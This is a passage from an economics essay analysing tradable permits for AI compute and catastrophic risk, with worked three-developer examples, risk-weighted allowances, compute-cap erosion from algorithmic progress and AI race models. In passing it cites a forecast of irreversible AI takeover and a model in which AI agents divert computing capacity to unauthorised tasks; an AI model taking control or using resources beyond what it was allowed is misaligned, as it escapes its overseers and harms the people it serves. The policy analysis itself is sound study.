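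The equal split depends less on the market than the lopsided one does. Without trade, the equal split would produce $8,250 million of value and the lopsided one only $7,400 million, because C would have no compute and A would have more than it could use. The regulator can be careless about the initial allocation only if it is confident that trade will happen.

### What the result depends on

The market reaches the same result only if every developer takes the price as given. Under the lopsided allocation, A is the only seller and might hold back some allowances to raise the price. Trading also has to be free, because a fee would stop trades in which the combined gain is less than the fee. And developers have to surrender an allowance for every unit they use, since a developer that can avoid doing so has less reason to buy allowances.

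The result holds only if wealth does not affect how much compute a developer wants. Lü (2025), in *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges*, credits Leonid Hurwicz with a proof, published in 1995, that the independence claim needs quasi-linear preferences. These have the form v(x) + m, where m is money, so a richer person is willing to pay no more for x than a poorer one. Households often break this condition, since people tend to pay more for clean air as they get richer. A company that maximises profit should satisfy it, because the formula above has this form. A developer whose managers treat a windfall of free allowances as spare money for bigger experiments would break it.

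Borrowing limits are a more serious problem. Medema's version of the theorem requires that a lack of wealth does not stop people from paying what a right is worth to them. Suppose C starts with no allowances and can raise only $500 million to buy some. At $30 million each, it would like 30 units, which would cost $900 million. Because C can't spend that much, the price falls to $25 million. A then uses 75 units, B uses 55 and C uses 20, and total value drops from $8,650 million to $8,575 million. If C had received 50 free allowances, it would have used 30 without needing to raise any money. The loss in total value is small here, but C ends up with a third less compute because it started with no allowances. A start-up that investors find hard to judge could be in that position.

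Developers also need to know what compute is worth to them, and nobody can be sure how valuable a model will be before training it. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of Coase's bargain in which two parties discover their own gains and losses by trial and error. If property rights are clear and the parties can pay each other, they can learn to bargain so that their average loss per round, compared with the best joint choice, shrinks towards zero. That takes many rounds, and a company that trains a frontier model once or twice a year gets few, although it could learn faster from smaller runs.

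Last, the harm has to depend only on total use. Tietenberg, in *The Evolution of Emissions Trading*, notes that a single permit price is enough when only total emissions matter, but not when the location of the source matters too. Montgomery also found that when location matters, a market in simple emission permits reaches the least-cost outcome only from certain initial allocations, and sometimes from none. For AI, 150 units at a careful developer may be much safer than the same 150 at a careless one. The danger may also depend more on the size of the largest run than on the total.

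### Training runs come in large pieces

The proof assumes that developers can buy compute in small amounts and that each unit is worth less than the last. These assumptions may not hold for a large training run. Half the compute for a frontier model could produce a model that few customers want, so the second half would be worth more than the first.

In an extreme version of the example, a run needs exactly 60 units and anything less is useless. Under the same value curves, a run is worth $4,200 million to A, $3,000 million to B and $1,800 million to C. The cap of 150 allows two runs. The best outcome is for A and B to train, which gives a total value of $7,200 million and leaves 30 allowances unused.

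No market price matches supply to demand in this case. Just above $30 million, C stays out and the others need only 120 of the 150 allowances, so the unsold 30 push the price down. Just below $30 million, C also wants to train, and demand jumps to 180. At exactly $30 million, C is indifferent between training and staying out, so demand can be 120 or 180 but not 150.

The initial allocation can now change who trains. If A and B start with 60 allowances each and C with 30, A and B train, which is the best outcome. If instead A and C start with 60 each and B with 30, B needs 30 more. If C sold B 30, C could not train, and nobody would need its other 30. C will not accept less than $1,800 million for the 30 allowances, or $60 million each. At a price around $30 million per allowance, C keeps them, A and C train, and total value is $6,000 million.

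B and C could still make a private deal, since the 30 allowances are worth up to $3,000 million to B. But they would be bargaining one to one, as Coase's farmer and cattle-raiser did, and could easily disagree about how to split the gain of $1,200 million. An auction that accepted all-or-nothing bids for 60 allowances would avoid some of this trouble.

Real training is more flexible than the example. Developers can train a smaller model or stop a run early. In Bornstein and Bedi's formula, error falls smoothly as compute increases, which is the shape the proof requires. Answering customers' questions and running small experiments are also easy to divide. Idle allowances matter less when each run is a small part of the cap.

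Indivisible runs therefore cause more trouble under some caps than others. Under a broad cap on all compute, thousands of small uses could absorb the allowances that large runs left over. Christoph's permits would cover only high-stakes training runs. If five companies each made two such runs a year, one run would use about a tenth of the cap, and almost as much could go unused. The independence property looks considerably weaker for such a scheme than for a cap on inference.

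### A cost-effective market can have the wrong cap

Even if every condition holds, the proof doesn't show that 150 was the right number of allowances. That depends on how much harm each unit of compute does to other people. If the harm were $30 million per unit, 150 would be right, because the price would equal the harm. At $20 million the best total would be 180 units, and at $45 million it would be 105. The market price doesn't measure this harm, because it reflects only what compute is worth to developers. The regulator setting a cap therefore has to estimate the harm, whereas Coase's farmer and cattle-raiser include it in their deal.

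With a tax of $30 million per unit, the three developers would again use 70, 50 and 30 units. William Baumol and Wallace Oates proposed this kind of tax for pollution in 1971, and they too left the choice of target to politics. Dales had objected that a regulator would have to keep changing the tax until pollution reached the chosen level, but Baumol and Oates thought these adjustments would be easy.

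In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman compared caps and taxes under uncertainty, in a paper that Berta connects to a long "price versus quantity" debate. Suppose the regulator chooses a cap of 150 or a tax of $30 million, and every unit then turns out to be worth $15 million more than the regulator expected. Use stays at 150 under the cap and the price rises to $45 million, while under the tax use rises to 195.

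If each unit does $30 million of harm, however many there are, the tax leads to the right number of units. The extra 45 units are worth $37.5 million each on average, so the cap loses about $340 million of net value by preventing them. Suppose instead that harm jumps to $200 million per unit beyond 150 units, perhaps because that much compute is enough for some dangerous capability. The extra 45 units then do $9,000 million of harm and produce less than $1,700 million of value, so the cap prevents a net loss of about $7,300 million.

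The cap does worse if compute turns out to be worth $15 million *less* than expected. The tax would cut use to 105, while the cap would still allow 150, but that mistake costs only about $340 million. Weitzman's rule puts the comparison in general terms. When both curves are straight lines, the expected advantage of a tax over a cap is

σ²(b − h)/(2b²),

where σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the value of compute, b is how fast marginal value falls as total use grows, and h is how fast marginal harm rises. A tax is better if h is smaller than b, and a cap is better if h is larger. In the three-developer example b is one third, because the value of another unit falls by a third of a million dollars for each unit added to the total.

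A regulator will rarely know at what level harm suddenly jumps. If the jump is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 units, expected harm per unit rises by $1.7 million for each unit added over that range. That is five times as steep as the fall in value, so a cap still beats a tax, but the best cap is then about 108 units rather than 150. Trade would make a cap of 150 cheap to meet, but the cap would still be far too loose.

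Uncertainty about harm does not by itself favour a tax or a cap, but for AI it is probably linked to uncertainty about how profitable compute will be. A better training method could make each unit of compute both more profitable and more dangerous. Under a fixed tax, developers would then use more compute just as each unit became riskier. A cap would hold total compute steady while the regulator decided whether to lower it.

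## What changes when the same compute is riskier in some hands than in others?

So far, every unit of compute has created the same risk, whoever used it. Now suppose, again with invented figures, that developer C has weak safeguards, so each unit of compute it uses creates three units of risk, compared with one for A or B. If A starts with 100 allowances, B with 50 and C with none, and nobody trades, the three create 150 units of risk. But A's last units of compute are worth almost nothing to it, so it sells 30 allowances to C at $30 million each. Total compute stays at 150 units, while risk rises to 70 + 50 + 3 × 30 = 210 units.

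The sale adds $900 million of value and 60 units of risk, so it leaves society worse off if each unit of risk causes more than $15 million of expected harm. Neither A nor C has to consider that harm.

Trade can also lower risk. Under an equal split without trade, C would use all 50 of its units, and total risk would be 250. If C sells 20 units to A, total risk falls to 210. With trade, every initial allocation leads to the same final use of 70, 50 and 30 units, and so to the same total risk of 210. The independence property still holds, but the regulator can no longer infer from it that the outcome is good.

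### Charging more allowances for riskier compute

The regulator could cap risk instead of compute and charge each developer r_i allowances per unit of compute, where r_i is its risk weight: 1 for A and B, and 3 for C. If allowances trade at price λ and developer i starts with e_i of them, it maximises

v_i(x_i) − λ(r_i·x_i − e_i).

The free allowances drop out of the decision as before. One more unit of compute now uses up r_i allowances, so the developer stops where

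v_i′(x_i) = r_i·λ.

With a risk cap of 210, the level that plain trading reached, the price has to satisfy

(100 − λ) + (80 − λ) + 3(60 − 3λ) = 210.

This gives λ = 150/11, or about $13.6 million.

| Market | Units used by A, B and C | Total compute | Total risk | Total value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain allowances | 70, 50, 30 | 150 | 210 | 8,650 |
| Risk-weighted allowances | about 86, 66, 19 | about 172 | 210 | about 8,977 |

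The weights add $327 million of value at the same risk, because compute moves to developers that can use it more safely. The regulator could instead keep value at the original $8,650 million and reduce risk to about 188 units.

C now pays about $41 million in allowances for each unit of compute, and A pays $13.6 million. Moving a unit from A to C would therefore create $27 million more value, but it would also create two more units of risk, and the allowances for those cost the same $27 million at the market price. The current allocation looks wasteful only if risk is ignored.

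The weights also give C a financial incentive to become safer. If the price stayed at $13.6 million, safeguards that lowered C's weight from 3 to 2 would be worth about $350 million to it. Christoph's risk-weighted permits rely on this incentive.

### What happened with sulphur dioxide

The American sulphur dioxide market treated every ton alike, although a ton emitted upwind of a city does far more harm than one emitted in open country. In *Efficient Pollution Regulation* (2009), the economists Nicholas Muller and Robert Mendelsohn proposed trading allowances at ratios based on the damage caused by a ton from each source, and estimated that this would save between $310 million and $940 million a year. They published a correction to their mortality rates in 2012, so the range is best treated as rough.

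To find the ratios, they used a model of how pollution spreads and harms people. They added one ton at a single source, recalculated national damage, and repeated this for nearly 10,000 sources. A summary published by the Cato Institute in 2010 compares Hudson County, New Jersey, just upwind of New York City, with rural Klamath County, Oregon. Klamath County would have to cut 50 tons to offset one more ton in Hudson County. A 2007 draft, *Efficient Pollution Regulations*, proves that trades at such ratios leave total damage unchanged. In the AI example, A would give up three units of compute for each unit C gained.

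Plain trading seems to have moved pollution towards people. *The social cost of trading* (Henry, Muller and Mendelsohn, 2011) estimated that trades between 2000 and 2007 raised damages by $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion a year compared with the initial allocation, or by $2.4 billion to $3.2 billion using the US Environmental Protection Agency's higher value for a life. It estimated the savings in pollution-control costs at $0.7 billion to $2.1 billion, so the added damages may have exceeded the savings. Plants where cutting emissions was expensive tended to be in places where emissions did the most harm. The same pattern among AI developers would make plain trading worse. If A, which values compute most, were the risky developer instead of C, the market would end at 290 units of risk.

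Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits of the Acid Rain Program*, found that damages in 2002 were $2.1 billion higher with trading than if plants had kept to their own allowances. Sellers were more often in the thinly populated West, and buyers in the Midwest and East. But for the 761 generating units whose costs they could model, trading did slightly less damage than a uniform emission standard with the same total emissions, and cost about $200 million less. They warn against subtracting one result from the other, because the $2.1 billion covers every plant in the programme. Henry and colleagues, however, had found trading worse than a uniform standard. The evidence that trading shifted emissions towards cities is therefore stronger than the evidence that the programme did net harm.

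### When the weights mislead

Weights equal to relative harm are the best choice if the regulator knows what compute is worth to each developer. If it doesn't, plain allowances can do better. Suppose each unit of risk does $13.6 million of harm, which makes 210 the right cap given what the regulator knows. C's compute then turns out to be worth $60 million more per unit than expected. The risk-weighted market holds risk at 210 and produces $10,450 million of value. The plain market lets C expand to 70 units, which raises risk to 290 and value to $11,650 million. The extra 80 units of risk do about $1,090 million of harm, which is less than the $1,200 million of extra value.

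Fowlie and Muller (2019), in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary across Sources*, found a similar reversal in a large American emissions market when reducing pollution was more expensive than expected. Under a tax, charging by damage remained the better policy. The reversal depends on harm rising at a constant rate as emissions increase, as does the case for a tax over a cap.

*Optimal Trading Ratios for Pollution Permit Markets* (Holland and Yates, 2014) shows how a regulator could adjust the weights to account for what it doesn't know. The regulator would give a more favourable weight to sources whose emissions tend to be high when the permit price is high, so that total emissions could grow when cuts were unusually expensive. In the paper's examples, the gains ranged from substantial to trivial. For AI, this could mean giving the riskiest developer a discount because its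 demand was hard to predict, and that would be difficult to defend in public. The method would also require more knowledge of developers' finances than any regulator is likely to have at first.

Fraas and Lutter (2012), in a comment on *Efficient Pollution Regulation*, pointed out that the damage model gave negative figures for nitrogen oxides in many urban counties, meaning that another ton appeared to reduce harm. Some compute might also deserve a negative weight, such as compute for safety research that makes every developer's models safer. A developer would then earn allowances by using more of it, and the regulator would have to guess at baselines, as in a credit programme.

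### Allowances measured in probability

For the gravest harms, a regulator could define a unit of risk as an amount of probability. If a developer has a chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given month, it could surrender

u = −ln(1 − p)

units, where ln is the natural logarithm. For small chances this is almost the same as p: a 1% chance costs 0.01005. The logarithm is useful because the chance that independent developers all avoid a catastrophe is the product of their separate chances, and it turns the product into a sum:

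−ln[(1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)(1 − p_3)] = u_1 + u_2 + u_3.

If three developers each run an independent 1% risk of disaster a month, the chance that all three get through the month is 0.99³, so the combined risk is about 3%. Over a year the combined risk is about 30% (1 − 0.99³⁶), but adding up the percentages would give 36%. The error grows with larger risks. Seven independent gambles with a 1-in-6 chance of disaster carry a combined risk of 72%, but their percentages add up to 117%. In logarithmic units the seven total 1.28 whether a developer declares them separately or as one project.

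The regulator would set the cap by working backwards from the risk it was willing to accept. To limit the chance of catastrophe in a year to 10%, it would issue −ln(0.9), or about 0.105 units, enough for three developers to each run a risk of 0.29% a month. If it issued the same number every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would grow to 65% after ten years. To limit risk over the whole decade, it would have to issue one stock of allowances and not replace them.

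A developer that survived the first year might argue that it should get its allowances back because its gamble harmed nobody. Past luck doesn't make the next gamble more dangerous, and if a 10% risk was worth taking once, it may be worth taking again. But a public that agreed to a total risk of 10% has not agreed to 10% every year, and a fixed stock of allowances keeps developers within that total.

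Risk contracts, an idea from around 2016, would give each living person a tiny budget of risk to humanity's survival, for example a chance of 10⁻¹⁵. Anyone planning a dangerous experiment would have to buy enough of these budgets to cover its risk. A seller would also have to deduct something for the chance that the buyer broke the rules, which would make sales to untrustworthy buyers expensive or impossible. One advantage of giving the budgets to the public is that the people who bear the risk could charge for it or refuse to sell.

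The quantities are far from any now under discussion. Eight billion budgets of 10⁻¹⁵ add up to a chance of about 1 in 125,000. One developer running a 1% risk for one month would need 1,250 times that.

### A risk limit for each company

The 1% figure comes from the last of the four options that AI Futures Project published in August 2026, a limit on each company's assessed risk. Under the example rule, a company must create less than a 1% risk per month of human extinction or permanent loss of control to AI. Outside assessors with an employee's level of access would each estimate the company's risk over a coming period. The regulator would combine their estimates, giving any one assessor the same weight for every company.

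AI Futures Project derives the limit from a hypothetical forecast. In that forecast, getting from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at almost everything takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Risk limits could reduce that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group converts the 40% to an average of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies, which would together reach 40% after about 17 months. It calls this limit "enormously high" and contrasts it with American aviation rules, which allow a 1-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

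Companies could not trade their limits under this proposal, so a company that has reduced its risk to 0.9%, just below the 1% limit, gains nothing from the regulator by spending more to reach 0.4%. If it could sell the unused part of its limit, each further reduction would earn it money. Companies that can reduce risk cheaply would then do more of the reducing, and a company with a valuable but riskier project could pay them for it.

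A market would also hold total risk steady when companies enter. With a limit of 1% a month each, three companies can create a total risk of 3% a month and ten can create 9.6%. Under a cap on total risk, the seven newcomers would have to buy allowances from the first three or from the regulator.

But trade would use up the slack under a fixed limit. If two companies each run a risk of 1% a month and a third runs 0.4%, the total is 2.4%. Once the third company can sell its spare 0.6%, the total goes back to 3%. For trade to make the public safer as well as the companies richer, the regulator would have to issue fewer allowances than the sum of the old limits.

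### Where risks do not add up

Developers that rely on the same methods can fail for the same reason, so a trade can raise the true risk even when the recorded total stays the same. Suppose developers A, B and C all use a training technique with a 1% chance of a hidden, catastrophic flaw, and that if it fails for one, it fails for all. Each surrenders allowances for a 1% risk, so the recorded total is about 3%, but the true risk is 1%. If C stops work and sells its allowances to A, which uses them for an unrelated project with its own 1% risk, the recorded total is still about 3%. The true risk doubles to about 2%, because A and B still use the shared technique.

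Competition also makes risk weights harder to set, because one developer's risk can depend on another's speed. In the risk-weighted market, A uses about 86 units. If B cuts its safety testing whenever A uses more than 80, and this raises B's weight from 1 to 1.5, B's 66 units create about 100 units of risk and total risk rises from 210 to 243. If the regulator reassessed B, B would need 33 more allowances, while A, whose expansion caused the increase, would pay nothing extra. To charge A correctly, the assessor would have to predict how B would react.

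The same problem extends across borders. AI Futures Project estimates that American companies lead Chinese ones by four to eight months. It attributes much of China's progress to American algorithms and to distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). An American developer that advances the frontier therefore adds to what its rivals can do, even if its own safeguards are excellent. The group concedes that it would be hard to price this effect through short-term assessments of a single company.

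Some harm also can't be repaired. A power station that emits too much sulphur dioxide can surrender extra allowances the following year, but no later restraint makes up for human extinction, and the threat of a fine won't deter a company that would not survive to pay it. Developers would therefore have to surrender risk allowances before starting a project, based on a forecast, rather than at the end of the year.

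A probability also leaves out how bad the outcome would be. A 1% chance of a $1 billion accident and a 1% chance of extinction use up the same number of logarithmic units. AI Futures Project favours thresholds at several levels of severity, from catastrophe to extinction. In a permit market, each level would need its own cap, with no trade between levels, so that nobody could cover a risk of extinction with allowances saved by preventing smaller accidents.

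### Why a fixed compute cap loosens every year

Risk per unit of compute also changes over time at the same developer. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute, so a cap of 150 units permits more capable models each year. Researchers disagree widely about how fast this happens.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the improvement at roughly 2 to 6 times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, which covered 2012 to 2023, as finding about 3 times a year for pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. MIRI's own analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 gives 16 to 60 times a year.

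Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 tests into one capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k·ln(F) + b.

Here k is how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168, and among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This estimate is sensitive to k, which was calculated from only twelve models, and the factor's full range is from 1 (no improvement) to 50.

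| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Size of a 150-unit cap after one year that would hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | About 3 times | 50 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 25 to 75 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | About 6 times (range 1 to 50) | 25 (range 3 to 150) |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 2.5 to 9 |

MIRI's figures are so high partly because they measure how little compute developers need to match a level of performance that others have already reached, and because they include gains from later stages of training. Recent models also do more of their reasoning while answering, which training compute doesn't include, and they may have seen more of the test questions beforehand. The MIRI range matters most for small developers below a compute threshold, who could soon reproduce today's best models. For a cap on the leading developers,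 the estimate of 6 is probably the better guide.

A fixed cap would still slow progress. Ho and colleagues calculate that capability would rise by about 0.3 points a year if training compute were held constant, compared with the 0.55 points they measured at the frontier. On those figures, freezing compute would cut the yearly gain by a little less than half.

The slowdown could be larger, because some algorithms help only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed modern improvements from small language models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together these improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gains the researchers could reconstruct came from two changes whose benefit grew with compute: the switch to the transformer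 (the design behind current language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. If that pattern continued, a cap that stopped compute from growing would also slow algorithmic progress. However, this conclusion is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and frontier models are many thousands of times larger.

AI systems that do AI research could have the opposite effect. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a feedback loop in which better software speeds up the search for still better software. A strong enough loop could make AI extremely powerful very quickly without more hardware. But experiments on new algorithms also use compute, so a broad cap would slow the loop somewhat. A cap on training alone might miss much of this compute.

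A risk cap can adjust to better algorithms through its weights. Suppose new algorithms make every unit of compute twice as dangerous, so the weights become 2, 2 and 6. Under a fixed cap of 150 compute units, risk would double to 420. Under a risk cap of 210, A would use 62.5 units, B would use 42.5 and C would use none. Total compute would fall from about 172 units to 105. If the algorithms also doubled the value of compute to all three developers, each would use the same amount of compute, but an allowance would be twice the price.

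A regulator that keeps compute as the unit would have to shrink the cap instead. For this reason, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends a built-in way of updating compute thresholds. A schedule announced in advance would help developers plan, but an error in it would compound. If the regulator divided the cap by 3 each year but algorithms became 6 times as efficient each year, the cap would be 8 times too loose after three years. If algorithms had not improved at all, it would be 27 times too tight.

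Frequent measurement could limit the error. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but their method raised false alarms in 38% of the runs where nothing had changed. A regulator could investigate when the method raises an alarm, and issue allowances for only a year at a time so that it could act on what it found.

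## What do unequal stakes among developers do to the result?

Developers differ in more than riskiness. A disaster would hurt some more than others, and so would losing to a rival. They also disagree about how likely a disaster is, and some have far more money. The table shows the effect of each difference under a fixed cap, in a market where every developer takes the price as given.

| What differs between developers | Does final use depend on the initial allocation? | Does trade get the most value out of the cap? |
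|---|---|---|
| Loss from a shared disaster | No | Yes, but the cap itself may be too loose |
| Loss when rivals as a group get more compute | No | Yes for the developers, but perhaps not for their users |
| Loss when one particular rival gets more compute | No | No |
| Beliefs about their own risk | No | No, if some are mistaken |
| Cash and credit | Yes | No |

### Losses from a shared disaster

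Suppose every unit of compute costs developer i an expected h_i in harm, whoever uses the unit. With a cap of Q, the developer's payoff is

v_i(x_i) − p(x_i − e_i) − h_i·Q.

The last term does not change when developers trade allowances, because any unit one developer declined to buy would go to another. A developer with a lot to lose therefore trades exactly like one with nothing to lose.

These losses do affect what the cap should be. In the three-developer example, suppose eight parties (the developers and five others) each lose $5 million for every unit used. Together they lose $40 million per unit, which is more than the $30 million price, so the best cap is 120 units, where the price would also be $40 million. Lowering the cap from 150 to 120 would cost the developers $1,050 million in lost value and prevent $1,200 million of harm.

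Allowance holders will not make this cut themselves by retiring allowances, which means giving them up unused. A party that retires one gives up $30 million and saves itself only $5 million, while the other $35 million of benefit goes to everyone else. Developers therefore use all 150. Giving the allowances to the parties at risk would not help, because each would do better to sell. Retirement works only if one party's own loss exceeds the price, or if the parties act together, for instance through a government. Environmental groups and school classes did retire some American sulphur dioxide allowances, but very few compared with the millions issued each year.

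The proposal to give each living person a tiny budget of extinction risk has the same weakness. Someone who refuses to sell gives up the whole price of their budget, but eight billion people share the reduction in risk.

Pinter (2026) finds a similar gap in a model of investment in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*. Firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to unauthorised tasks, and more diversion makes an economy-wide loss more likely. Each investor is too small to affect that probability and ignores it, so a small coordinated cut in capacity can leave people better off. With two sectors, the result can reverse. In a numerical example, more AI capacity in consumer devices makes software relatively scarce and raises its price, so AI agents in software companies do more useful work and total diversion falls. A charge on capacity then helps in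 one sector and does harm in the other, which is a problem for a permit market with a single price.

### When countries choose their own caps

Nobody may have the authority to set one cap for all countries. Helm (2003), in *International emissions trading with endogenous allowance choices*, studied what happens when each country decides how many tradable allowances to issue. D'Amato and Valentini (2011), in *A Note on International Emissions Trading with Endogenous Allowance Choices*, set out the model in full. Issuing one more allowance gains a country the price p but costs it h_i in harm. It also lowers the price slightly, which helps countries that buy and hurts countries that sell. These price effects cancel out across all countries, which leaves

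p = the average of the countries' h_i.

The best price would equal their sum, since each unit harms every country.

Suppose A, B and C are now countries with the same value curves as the developers, and each unit does $5 million of harm to A, $10 million to B and $15 million to C. The total harm is $30 million per unit, so the best total is 150 units. If each country chooses how many allowances to issue, they issue 105, 70 and 35, or 210 in all, and the price falls to $10 million. A sells 15 to C. Trade still puts the 210 units where they are worth most, but the total is 60 units too high.

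Without trade, A would have allowed itself 95 units and C 45. Trade leads A to issue more allowances, because it can sell them, and C to issue fewer, because it can buy them. Here the two changes cancel out, so the total is 210 either way. If C's marginal value fell twice as fast, trade would lower the total from 187.5 to 185. If A's marginal value fell twice as fast instead, trade would raise the total from 162.5 to 165. Helm found more generally that trade can raise or lower the total. Countries may all approve a trading system that increases pollution, or fail to agree on one that would reduce it.

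A central cap of 150 would make the three countries $600 million better off in total. But if they split the allowances equally, A would be $850 million worse off than when each country chose its own number. A would refuse to join unless it received at least 79 of the 150 allowances. D'Amato and Valentini prove that in some cases no division of allowances would persuade every country to accept a central cap.

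Carbone, Helm and Rutherford (2008), in *The Case for International Emission Trade*, are more hopeful. They simulated six world regions whose governments acted in their own interest, and found that emission cuts could be almost twice as large with permit trade as without it. The best results came from small groups in which a region that cared about the climate and found cuts expensive bought permits from China or the former Soviet Union. With few sellers, each had a reason to issue fewer permits to keep the price up. Carbone et al. warn against treating the figures as precise. It is also hard to know whether any two countries would fit this pattern for AI.

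These models assume that money can move between countries only as payment for permits. *Who Should Abate Carbon Emissions?* (Chichilnisky and Heal, 1994) found that efficiency requires the marginal cost of cutting emissions to be equal everywhere only if countries can make lump-sum transfers to each other, or if one ignores how the costs are distributed. Suppose another unit of compute is worth $40 million in one country and $20 million in another. Moving a unit from the second country to the first gains the first $40 million and loses the second $20 million, a net gain of $20 million. But if nobody can compensate the second country, the move makes one country better off only by making the other worse off, so the unequal allocation already counts as efficient. *Optimal Global Dynamic Carbon Abatement* (Anthoff, 2011) extended this reasoning to a century of climate policy in sixteen regions.

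But a permit sale compensates the seller. At a price of $30 million, each country in the example gains $10 million. Chichilnisky and Hammond (2016), in *The Kyoto Protocol and Beyond*, point out that the 1994 result assumes each country consumes exactly what it produces, which rules out both permit sales and aid. They prove that when countries can sell permits, a suitable initial allocation lets every country consume at least as much as before, with the same total emissions.

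### Stakes in winning

A developer can also lose profits when its rivals get more compute. Suppose developer A loses $15 million for every unit that B and C use between them. Under a fixed cap, each unit A buys is one that they lack. If A recognises this, it will pay $15 million more per unit, and it stops buying where

v_A′(x_A) + 15 = p.

The price rises from $30 million to $35 million, and A, B and C use 80, 45 and 25 units. Counting A's losses to its rivals, the developers together are $75 million better off than with 70, 50 and 30 units. The initial allocation makes no difference. If all three developers feared their rivals equally, each would bid $15 million more, the price would rise from $30 million to $45 million, and their use would stay at 70, 50 and 30 units.

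Users don't take part in these trades. A may lose the $15 million because competition from B and C forces it to lower its prices. If so, A's customers gain what A loses, and A's extra purchases reduce total value by $75 million once we count their interests. In a market with few traders, A might even buy allowances just to shut a rival out.

The market does worse when a developer fears one rival in particular. Suppose A loses $30 million for each unit B uses and nothing for each unit C uses. When A buys another unit, the higher price makes B and C each give up half a unit. B's half unit would have cost A $15 million, so A values the purchase at that much extra, and the market again ends at 80, 45 and 25 units.

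| Outcome | Units used by A, B and C | Value of compute ($ million) | A's loss from B's compute ($ million) | Net value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ignores its loss | 70, 50, 30 | 8,650 | 1,500 | 7,150 |
| A takes it into account when buying | 80, 45, 25 | 8,575 | 1,350 | 7,225 |
| Best outcome for the three | 80, 30, 40 | 8,350 | 900 | 7,450 |

In the best outcome, C uses more compute because its use does not harm A. But the market charges B and C the same price, so A cannot reduce B's compute without also reducing C's.

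### Selling to buyers who fear each other

*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) works out how a seller could handle such fears. Its example is Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but worried about who else might get them, so they paid Ukraine to disarm. In the model, a seller has one object, and each buyer's loss depends on which rival wins it.

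Suppose three developers, A, B and C, would be affected by who gets a permit for one very large training run, and only A and B can use it. The permit is worth $500 million to A, but if A wins, B loses $100 million and C loses $300 million, for a net gain of $100 million. It is worth $400 million to B, and if B wins, A and C lose $50 million each, for a net gain of $300 million. In an ordinary auction, A would bid up to $550 million, its own value plus what it would lose if B won. B would bid up to $500 million, so A would win even though the three would be better off overall if B did. Resale would not fix this. If B held the permit, it would sell to A for between $500 million and $550 million, and C's loss would rise from $50 million to $300 million without C having any say in the sale.

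The seller in the model also charges the losers. It would sell to B for $500 million and charge C $250 million, which is how much more C loses if A wins than if B wins. C would pay because the seller threatens to sell to A if it refuses. If every sale did more harm than good, the seller would keep the permit and charge all the buyers for not selling it, much as Ukraine did.

This procedure is efficient only if the seller knows how much harm each buyer would do. If only the buyers know, the seller cannot learn it from their bids, because the harm a buyer would do to others does not affect what that buyer will pay. The seller has to rely on the average harm, so it may sell to an unusually harmful buyer. It may also refuse a worthwhile sale because it is holding out for more money. The seller in Jehiel and colleagues' model wants to maximise its revenue, whereas a safety regulator could hardly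 threaten to give a dangerous permit to the developer everyone else fears most.

### What recent AI race models find

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to improve their AI, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

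Suppose the profits of two equally capable firms would grow by 10% a year if both raced and by 5% if both kept pace with safety. The formulas imply that the firms do better pacing together if racing brings a constant risk of disaster above 5% a year. But either may still race if it expects the other to. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, the firms could settle into either at intermediate levels, and only pacing is stable when the risk is high.

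In the pacing case, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond safety and then pauses. Fudenberg and Koh do not include a permit market. If there were one, the leader might have spare allowances when the follower wanted more, so trade could narrow the gap. But the leader would lose profit as its rival caught up, and would want a price that covered that loss.

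*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, where racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the cost of catastrophe is high enough, both pause out of self-interest. If the cost is lower and the countries are nearly level, both race. Under other conditions, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it reduces each country's policy to a single choice between two options.

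A critic of *AI 2040* doubts that China would want a deal with the United States, because China may not expect to fall behind. AI Futures Project conceded that this would weaken its argument, but said that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal. This is compatible with Roussel and colleagues' account of a laggard that races, because a country that is behind may want an agreement that binds both sides and still race if there isn't one.

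A cap on compute also lets developers decide how much of it to spend on safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and others in which dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more competitors shifts those resources towards speed. Trade that spread compute across more developers might have the same effect. The paper's own model separates the pressure to race into impatience, the danger each firm creates for others, and competition for a prize. A price on risk could make developers pay for the danger they create, but they would still compete for the prize.

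### Beliefs about risk

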